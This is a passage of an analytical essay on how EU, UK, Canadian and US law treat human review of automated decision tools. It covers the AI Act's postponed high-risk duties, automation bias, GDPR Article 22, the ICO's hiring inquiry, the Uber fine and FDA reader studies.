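The EU's AI Act classes many of the tools that caseworkers, recruiters, lenders and doctors use as "high-risk". Most of the duties for such systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, which came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the new dates. For stand-alone tools in sensitive areas such as hiring and benefits, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The articles on conformity assessment and on monitoring after sale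 formally began to apply in August 2026, but they have little effect until the postponed duties start.

In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators attribute the new compliance dates to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment frameworks. Tools that reach the market before those dates must comply by 2 August 2030 if public authorities use them. Other tools released before then must comply only if their design changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using a hiring tool from 2027 that never meets the requirements.

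Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty to address their staff's "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. They originally had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of it, as far as they could. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support its development, and the Act now states that they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. An assessor can therefore ask a benefits office what training it offered, but can't insist that the caseworkers understood the training.

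### Which tools count as high-risk

A stand-alone tool is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include evaluating eligibility for public benefits, filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, helping police assess whether someone will reoffend, and helping a court apply the law to the facts.

Article 6 exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the tool must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider judges whether its own tool qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the tool, but needs no one's approval.

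Researchers can measure whether a tool influences the people who use it by comparing decisions made with and without its output, as they did in Dane County. Article 6 does not require providers to make this comparison. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see this as a loophole. Software that compares an examiner's grades with their past grading might qualify for the exemption because it is not meant to replace or influence the finished grades without proper human review. But the examiner might defer to it anyway, and Article 6 sets no standard for what the reviewer must do.

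The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Fraud scores, applicant rankings and reoffending scores seem to fit that definition, so the exemption probably matters more for tools that sort documents or check finished work.

When the European Commission considers adding uses to the list, it must take into account whether a human can override the tool. The criteria do not include how well people use that ability.

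### Duties of the provider

The Act treats the tool and the people who use it in different terms:

| Provision | About the tool | About people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks; test against metrics set in advance | Consider users' likely knowledge and training, and foreseeable misuse |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively | Enable overseers to understand, override and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias |
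| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve appropriate accuracy and declare it | Make it resilient to errors that arise when people interact with it |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Describe the use, the people affected and the risks | Describe the oversight measures |
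| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the tool against Articles 8 to 15 | Check the provider's part of oversight only |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect data on performance throughout the tool's life | No express requirement |

Under Article 9, the provider has to consider what could go wrong when people use the tool as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by supplying technical information. The provider therefore has to address a confusing warning screen, but not a manager's demand that each caseworker finish forty claims a day, even if overwork causes more wrongful refusals than the screen does.

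Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. The provider chooses suitable metrics and declares the results in the instructions. Its technical documentation must also state the tool's accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use it.

The Act's oversight rules specify a checking procedure only for tools that remotely identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. For other tools, the provider decides which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer.

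The provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself for every use on the list except biometrics, checking its own quality-management system and technical documents without an outside body. AI in a medical device goes through the procedure that already applies to the device, which can involve an outside body. In both cases, the assessment covers the requirements for the tool. It does not cover how many caseworkers an office employs or how it trains them, which fall under Article 26.

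### Duties of the deployer

Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it sets no test for any of these. The deployer must also monitor how the tool operates, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The logs required by Article 12 may be of little use for judging reviewers. A tool must record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it operates, but the log must identify who checked a result only if the tool is used for remote biometric identification. A benefits tool could log every flag it raised without recording what the caseworker then decided. Unless the office linked the log to its own case records, it could not calculate even how often caseworkers overrode the tool.

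Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, so a city council would have to assess a hiring tool that a supermarket could use without an assessment. The council must set out the specific risks to applicants and what it will do if they occur. It must also include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures". It could probably meet this requirement by writing that a trained recruiter reviews every shortlist, without finding out whether the review changes anything.

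After a tool is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the tool interacts with other AI systems, but the article does not mention how the tool interacts with people. The Omnibus also dropped a plan for binding rules on what a monitoring plan must contain. The Commission will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

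### The argument for a gap

The case that these provisions neglect the human part rests on four premises:

1. Harm depends on the final decision, which the tool and the reviewer produce together.
2. The accuracy figures that the Act requires describe the tool.
3. The Act treats the human part as a matter of capacities and measures, such as training and the power to override.
4. No provision expressly requires anyone to measure how well the reviewer and the tool decide together.

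If all four are true, a tool and its deployer could pass every assessment while nobody knows how good the resulting decisions are.

The field and laboratory evidence mostly supports the claim that harm depends on the decision the person and the tool produce together. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals who used an AI that ignored nationality still favoured one nationality over another. A fairness test of the AI could not have revealed this. The claim matters less where reviewers change almost none of the program's decisions, as at Poland's job centres. An assessor there could have learned nearly everything about the accuracy of the decisions by testing the program.

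The Act's wording supports the premise about accuracy figures, because the instructions must state the accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested". Two offices that bought the same tool would read the same accuracy figure, even if one employed people like reviewer A, who made the tool's results worse, and the other employed people like reviewer B, who improved them.

Under the EU AI Act, the technical documentation must include an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed", and a provider can hardly work out what people need without some idea of how they behave. But a provider can decide which measures are needed without checking whether they worked. The capacities listed in Article 14 also cover only some of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Understanding the tool gives the overseer epistemic access, a stop button gives causal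 power, and awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions quotas, targets or rewards, even though these can leave a capable caseworker with little reason to object.

The last premise is true mainly because it includes the word "expressly". Article 9 requires tests against metrics "appropriate to the intended purpose" and allows providers to test in real-world conditions. Providers could include reviewers in those tests, and some lawyers would say they are required to.

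### The contrary reading

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is the legal standard, because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the tool. They argue that a provider would make this requirement meaningless if it never checked whether its measures against automation bias work. The same reasoning could apply to other oversight measures.

The risk-management duty in Article 9 also supports this reading, because the provider must judge the risk that remains after its safeguards to be acceptable. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 honest applicants and the provider counts on caseworkers to clear them. The office wrongly refuses 40 people if caseworkers catch 60 of the errors, but 70 if they catch only 30. A provider that has never observed anyone use the tool doesn't know which figure to expect, so it has no good basis for calling the remaining risk acceptable.

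The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use. So if a tool is meant to help caseworkers find fraud without refusing honest people, its performance depends partly on whether it helps them do that. The Act also defines foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from predictable human behaviour, which might cover a caseworker who accepts every flag despite instructions to treat flags as advice.

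A provider would have good replies to the contrary reading. Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively, not that they actually do so. The provider must enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 9 covers only risks that design or information can reduce, and a provider cannot test staff whom its customers have not yet hired. The contrary reading is therefore persuasive as a case for requiring trials with typical users before sale, but much weaker as a case for requiring providers to measure how the staff of a particular office decide.

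Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, technical standards may matter more than either reading. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a great deal depends on whether and how the standard on human oversight, still in draft, requires testing.

### Who must prevent automation bias

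As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It requires the provider to supply the tool in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it, but it does not require anyone to reduce that tendency.

Laux and Ruschemeier compare this duty with psychological research on what causes automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, most of the training, the working environment and how far staff have to answer for their decisions. Some causes, such as tiredness and conscientiousness, belong to the individual, though an employer can influence them through rotas and recruitment. The Act therefore places its only explicit duty about automation bias on the provider, which controls fewer of the causes than the deployer.

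Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that a provider will only add a warning to the manual. The knee-scan experiment gives little reason to think this would be enough, since bad advice misled clinicians despite a warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that deployers share the duty. They read the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 as including any measures within the deployer's control that make overseers aware of automation bias. This is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention the bias. Focusing on awareness also leaves out some of the deployer's best options. For example, a lighter caseload might make people less likely to accept bad advice without making them more aware of that tendency.

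The duty could also produce overseers who, like reviewer A, object too readily. The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider may find it safer to design a tool that encourages overseers to reject its output. The extra mistakes would then harm the deployer and the people it decides about.

### Proving a breach

Awareness is a state of mind that a single decision rarely reveals. A caseworker who accepts a wrong flag may have deferred to the tool, or may have weighed the documents carefully and reached the same wrong answer. To tell these apart, an investigator needs many decisions and some idea of what the caseworker would have decided without the tool. The knee-scan study had both, as well as the correct diagnoses, but a benefits office usually has none of these.

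Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would usually be too expensive and slow. They suggest that courts will rely on psychologists to review the working conditions, for example by checking what overseers learned about automation bias and using timestamps to judge whether they were paying attention. Such a review could show that an office was prone to the bias, but it would be weaker evidence that the bias caused a particular refusal.

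The parties may also disagree about which decision was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider regards selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of another's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The ratio is 75 percent, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably see no unfairness and leave the shortlist unchanged. EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold, so a court could not use it to show that the overseer had missed an error.

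Proving that automation bias occurred raises these difficulties, but it may be easier to prove that a provider has no evidence that its safeguards work. Under Article 16, a provider must demonstrate that its tool meets the requirements if an authority makes a reasoned request. The authority could ask for the results of tests with real users, and it would not need to know the right answer to any past case. But it could object to missing results only on the contrary reading of Article 14, under which the measures must be effective.

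### Assessing a hiring tool

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and gives recruiters a ranked list. Its provider classed it as high-risk but stressed that it only supports recruiters and does not decide whom to hire.

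The assessors mapped what information each person or program had at each step. The automated scoring looked fairly safe because it translated each answer and scored it separately from the rest of the interview, which left few clues to the applicant's background. The provider had also tested its most-used scoring models itself and found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity.

Most of the problems involved the people around the models. Outside contractors scored some interviews instead of the models. They read each interview as a whole, which gave them more opportunity to favour or penalise a group. Recruiters could not see whether a score came from a model or a contractor. They could open every answer but could not change a score or the ranking, so disagreeing with the list took much more work than accepting it, especially with hundreds of applicants. The provider's risk assessment focused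 on the models' accuracy and fairness, and neither its tests nor its safeguards fully addressed the contractors or automation bias.

The assessors then compared three ways the municipality could use the tool for high-volume recruitment. It could screen applicants with the tool, then discard the scores and continue with video interviews as before. It could show recruiters the tool's score beside their own assessment of the video, with no rule for combining the two. Or it could drop the videos and let the tool produce the shortlist. The provider's accuracy figures would be the same in all three, but the recruiter would have progressively less independent evidence to catch a mistake with.

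Brännström and colleagues consider the screening option the least exposed to automation bias, because recruiters never see the scores when they make later decisions. However, even good recruiters cannot correct any mistakes the tool makes about the applicants it screens out, because they never meet those applicants.

This is a single case, and one of the researchers co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. The map shows where errors could enter but not how many did, and no one compared recruiters' choices with and without the tool. The municipality still found the exercise useful, and within three months it had added checkpoints and record-keeping routines to its hiring process.

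Tools for checking compliance tend to divide responsibilities as the Act does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the list of technical documents into questions for providers. In the hiring process they consider, software extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, and human-resources staff make the final choice. Punzi and colleagues describe meeting the technical requirements as only a first level of conformity, because full compliance also depends on how the organisation using the tool arranges its work.

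They also point out that many hiring tools rely on a language model from another company, which may not disclose how the model works. The tool's provider may then lack the information it needs to document the tool or explain an odd score to a recruiter, and better training for the recruiter would not fix that.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has governed the federal government's own use of such tools since 2019. It applies to the departments that use a system, not the companies that sell it, so the department responsible for the assessment also manages the people who decide.

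Before a department launches a system, it fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level depends on how seriously the decisions could affect things such as people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last, and how easily the department could reverse them. At Levels I and II, the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points and make the final decision. Requirements for training and outside review also become stricter as the level rises.

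The AI Act has no such general rule. It requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the tool's autonomy and the context, but it allows a high-risk tool to decide on its own while a person watches. In Baum and Laux's terms, Canada requires a gate for its most serious decisions, whereas the EU will usually accept a switch. Canada's rule is much easier to check, because an assessor has to establish whether a human made the final decision rather than whether oversight was effective.

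The impact level determines how much people must be involved, but the directive sets no standard for the reviewer's accuracy. It does require departments to monitor outcomes, which could reveal poor joint decisions. If officials are worse than the tool at judging risk, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were, requiring them to make the final decision would add errors in the cases where errors do the most harm. A government might still want a person to decide those cases for the sake of dignity or accountability, but the impact level does not show whether the official's involvement achieves either.

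## When human review counts in data-protection law

Canada's directive requires a person to make the government's most serious decisions. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK instead gives people extra rights when no person really made the decision. Those rights no longer apply if an organisation adds a real human decision, so regulators need a way to tell whether a person was really involved or only signed off on the automated result.

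### Article 22 and token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

Article 22 applies only if the decision has a legal effect, such as the refusal of a benefit, or a similarly significant one, such as the automatic refusal of online credit. An organisation may then fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that the decision is automated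 and explain the logic.

These duties don't apply if a person really took part in the decision. The GDPR's general rules, such as those on fairness and accurate data, still apply, but a rejected applicant can't use Article 22 to demand a review. The AI Act's oversight duty, by contrast, applies to a high-risk tool whether or not a person makes the final decision.

European data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In 2019 the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a tool's recommendation. They must weigh it up and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), organisations should also look for reviewers who routinely agree with the tool and can't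 show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated.

Frequent agreement with the tool is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that a review fails to count. Reviewer B, who overrode only 3.9 percent of outputs, could pass by keeping notes that show how B assessed each case.

### Scores that count as decisions

One company often produces a score that another acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. If a bank refuses a loan because of a low score, the bureau can say the bank decided, and the bank can say a member of its staff did.

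In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a credit bureau can make an automated decision just by producing a score, if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only a bank's refusal of a loan counted as the decision, the applicant would have no rights against the bureau under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the bank might not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

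A process can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a bank clerk has the final say. The court set no figure for how much influence is too much, but it relied on a finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. That pattern suggests the score influenced the clerks, but a clerk who never saw it might have refused many of the same people. The Dane County judge, for example, agreed with the tool's recommendations almost as often without seeing them as with them. A regulator who knew only how often the judge and the tool agreed would greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

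The ruling also makes the bureau's legal position depend on how other companies' staff behave. A cautious bureau would have to find out how its customers use the scores, or comply with Article 22 for all of them.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the article. Regulators have read the current wording as a prohibition with exceptions, while the new text would set out when automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it would also allow an organisation to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier to argue that a contract requires automation. The proposal, which is separate from the Omnibus that delayed the AI Act's duties, had not become law by August 2026.

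### UK law since February 2026

The UK has already loosened its version of the rule. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Organisations may now make significant decisions by computer alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though strict conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the change does not apply to earlier decisions.

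In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every such decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that an organisation using automated decision-making (ADM) must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A privacy notice that describes the system in general is not enough, because people need to know what influenced their own case.

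Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, describes what a reviewer should do and have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome, and the discretion and authority to change it
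- have enough training to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should meet these criteria each time they decide about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions without any review. Designing the tool or typing in the data doesn't count as review either. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

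In its draft guidance, the ICO says a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. A caseworker can meet the timing requirement by reviewing a day's refusals before the office releases them, but reviewing last month's refusals would be too late. An unused power of veto wouldn't be enough either, because someone has to consider each case.

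Human intervention under Article 22C is a review that someone requests after a solely automated decision. The reviewer must be able to change the result, and should consider the data that the tool used and any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation normally has one month to respond.

The criteria can be awkward to apply, as with the DWP's tool for benefit advances. The department hides the model's role from caseworkers, so they can't use any understanding of its logic, outputs or limitations, but this also makes it hard to say that the model makes their decisions. The guidance would work better here if it required reviewers to understand the tool only when they rely on its output.

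The draft guidance says that approving a benefit has a legal effect, just as refusing one does. If the same applies to advances, the department's automatic approvals could be solely automated decisions because no caseworker considers them, even though applicants have no reason to contest them.

Neither the final guidance nor the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions had appeared by mid-November 2026. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. Regulations that took effect on 12 May require the ICO to prepare the code. In *Automated decision-making*, Leiu (2026) expected the code before the end of the year, but the ICO was collecting evidence about AI agents for it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In a report on online advertising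 dated 13 November, the ICO (2026) described its work on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A new Information Commission has replaced the ICO (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026, *UK Report November 2026*), so the new body will have to finish both documents.

### Employers who thought that people decided

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO asked employers how they used automated hiring tools. It looked for likely users through web searches and case studies on tool providers' websites, then checked employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* reports that the ICO contacted 37 employers, holding video meetings with 16 and corresponding with the other 21. Taking part was voluntary, and some employers demonstrated their tools.

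Most of the employers thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

Many of the tools scored each applicant's suitability for the job. Employers generally said the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on the scores when many people applied. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring applicants.

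In one case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. Although trained to review every applicant, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red applicants solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Decisions by the same manager can therefore count as solely automated for some applicants but not for others.

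A manager who works this way can catch a weak applicant the tool rated green, but will almost never overturn a red rating for a strong one.

Employers buy these tools partly to avoid reading every application. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reviewing each application for five minutes would take more than 800 hours. The ICO says employers can either have someone meaningfully review every applicant or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. If an employer can't spare 800 hours, the second option at least lets it tell rejected applicants truthfully that the decision was automated.

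The inquiry can't show how common the problem is, because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use automation. The ICO relied on what employers chose to say and show, and did not carry out an audit or a formal investigation. It did not examine outcomes, so the inquiry can't establish how many good applicants were rejected.

Still, the findings give reason to doubt official statistics on automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because people usually remain involved. But the hiring inquiry found that employers often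 used this label wrongly. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but those checks could be as brief as the manager's glance at the reds.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that Uber's software made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

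The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the deactivation became permanent if a driver's ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

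Uber disputes part of this account. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling writes that Uber said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent. Uber has appealed, and as of early October no court had made a final decision.

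The case does little to clarify when a review is too superficial to count. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the CNIL, the French authority, which worked with the Dutch one, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". A court would have to decide whether reviews were meaningful only if it accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed some of the deactivations.

### California's definition

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it by producing an output that a business acts on without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

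The hiring manager who glances at red applicants would fail this test as well as the UK one. California requires less technical understanding, since a reviewer can know how to interpret a score without knowing the tool's logic or risks. California's definition also seems easier for lenders to satisfy than the SCHUFA ruling. A loan officer who studies the score and the rest of the file, then decides according to the score, has analysed the relevant information and used their authority. In the EU, the score could still count as the decision because the officer drew strongly on it.

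### Taking part and deciding well

A reviewer can pass all these tests and still decide badly. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had full authority, decided before anything took effect and regularly overrode the tool, but most judged risk worse than the tool did. Reviewer A would also pass, despite making the tool's results worse.

Tests of involvement might even make decisions worse. An employer that fears an inspection might press reviewers like B to override the tool more often, and the extra overrides could introduce more errors than they correct.

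The Dutch data-protection authority has come closest to asking about the quality of decisions. According to PPC Land, its draft guidance of March 2025 says reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the tool and must use it when warranted. But to check whether a reviewer did so, an inspector would need to know when the tool was wrong, and most offices don't have that information.

Defenders of these tests can reply that the law has aims besides accuracy. When the Dutch authority announced the Uber fine, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" if they have major consequences. The finding against Uber did not depend on whether the drivers had committed fraud. Even a driver who had cheated lost an income without anyone considering the case first. A human decision-maker can hear an explanation and answer for the result, and this can matter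 to people even if software would have been right more often.

This is a good argument about responsibility if the reviewer has the time and information to be responsible. It is weaker as an argument about contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, because the law gives its special rights to people whose cases no human decided. If a recruiter reads an application carefully and rejects it for a bad reason, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a second look. People may have other routes, since benefit claimants can usually appeal and the ICO found that many employers had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection. But the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that gaps in regulation will leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

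A right to challenge an automated decision can protect people just as well as a review before the decision. Suppose the benefits office's tool wrongly flags 100 honest applicants. If B reviews every flag, B clears 30 of them and the office refuses 70. If the office instead refuses all 100 automatically and offers a review to anyone who asks, 50 might ask. If reviewers clear 60 percent of those 50 after hearing their side, 30 people again get their money and 70 don't. These reviewers might well clear a larger share than B does, because applicants can supply facts that neither the tool nor the file contained.

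However, those 30 would wait longer for their money, and applicants who don't ask get nothing. Many may not know they can ask, since research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. People who are ill or who struggle with official letters may be especially unlikely to use it.

In its draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may reveal a problem with the tool. But people who think they have been wronged are more likely to ask for a review, so the share of successful challenges is not the tool's error rate. An office could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals in the same way, which might also find honest applicants who never complained.

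## Regulators that test people and tools together

Neither the AI Act nor data-protection law expressly requires anyone to measure how well people decide with a tool, but some safety regulators have required such evidence for years. In the United States, companies that sell certain image-reading software must show that doctors perform better with it than without it. Companies that design nuclear control rooms and airliner cockpits must show that trained crews can use them safely. Bank supervisors have also looked at how staff override models, but their requirements are much weaker.

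### Reader studies for medical images

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks possible abnormalities for a doctor to look at. For some of these tools, including those used to find breast cancer on mammograms or nodules on lung X-rays, the company must submit test results showing that the device "improves reader performance". FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to run the test, though companies can propose other methods.

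In the usual design, a group of clinicians read the same images with and without the tool. The study is "fully crossed" if every clinician reads every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The clinicians should resemble the tool's future users. The company uses biopsies, follow-up examinations or a panel of experts to establish which patients had the disease, and nobody on the panel should also be a reader in the study.

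If doctors will use the tool as a second check, they first read each image without it, then see its marks and can revise their answer. This can make the tool look better than it is, because doctors get extra time with each image and may be less thorough at first if they know that help is coming. To encourage thorough first readings, the FDA suggests withholding the tool's marks from a random share of cases and telling doctors which ones only after their first answer.

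If doctors will see the marks from the start, the company can use a crossover design. Each doctor reads half the cases with the tool and half without it, then swaps the halves in a second session. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that doctors forget the images, unless the company has evidence that a different gap is long enough. The knee-scan researchers left two weeks between sessions.

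The main measure is usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers rate how suspicious each case looks, for example from 1 to 100. The curve shows the share of diseased patients and the share of healthy patients they would flag at each cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Virginia's risk score, which ranked 57.9 percent of pairs correctly, had an area of 0.579.

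Like d′, the area does not depend on how readily a reader reports disease. If a tool only made doctors more suspicious of every image, the area would hardly change, but the doctors would send more healthy patients for further tests. The FDA therefore also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, based on the reader's actual decision whether to call the patient back.

### Variation among readers and cases

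A tool may help some doctors more than others, and it may help more on some images than on others. If a company tests ten doctors on 200 images, with and without the tool, the 2,000 pairs of readings are therefore not independent. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases.

The principle is easiest to see if the score is simply the share of correct readings. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the tool's benefit across readers, σ_C the same across cases, and σ_E the variation left over. With R readers and C cases, the standard error of the average benefit is

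√(σ_R²/R + σ_C²/C + σ_E²/(RC))

If these standard deviations are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, the standard error with ten readers and 200 cases is 2.8 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 2,000 reader-case pairs as independent would get 1.1 points. If accuracy rose by four points with the tool, that analyst would report a clear benefit, although the rise could easily be due to chance. Even with an unlimited number of readers, the standard error would be 2.1 points, because they would all be reading the same 200 cases.

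A study of this kind tested Overjet's PARL Assist, which looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays. According to a summary of the company's FDA filing by the consultancy Innolitics, the area under the curve was 0.048 higher when readers had the tool (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.066), which means they ranked about five more pairs in every hundred correctly.

Such a result shows that people do better with the tool than without it, but not that they do better than the tool alone. The FDA covers the tool's standalone accuracy in separate guidance, and does not recommend requiring readers to do better than the tool. Most of the combinations of people and AI in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues would probably pass the FDA's test, even though on average the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The FDA's comparison makes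 sense if the realistic alternative is a doctor without the tool, but not if an office is deciding whether it needs a reviewer at all.

The conditions are also artificial. Companies may include a much higher proportion of patients with the disease than a clinic would see, because a study of a rare disease would otherwise have to be enormous. Readers who notice this may become more suspicious, and they know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. A field trial, like the Swedish mammography trial, avoids both problems but needs many more patients.

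The FDA advises against adding cases to a reader study based on how the tool performed on them, so such a study should contain far fewer of the tool's errors than the heart-sound experiment did. It therefore gives a better estimate of the tool's average benefit but a poor one of how well doctors catch its mistakes.

### Decision support that needs no review

Much medical software never faces such a test. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current version, dated 29 January. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

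1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
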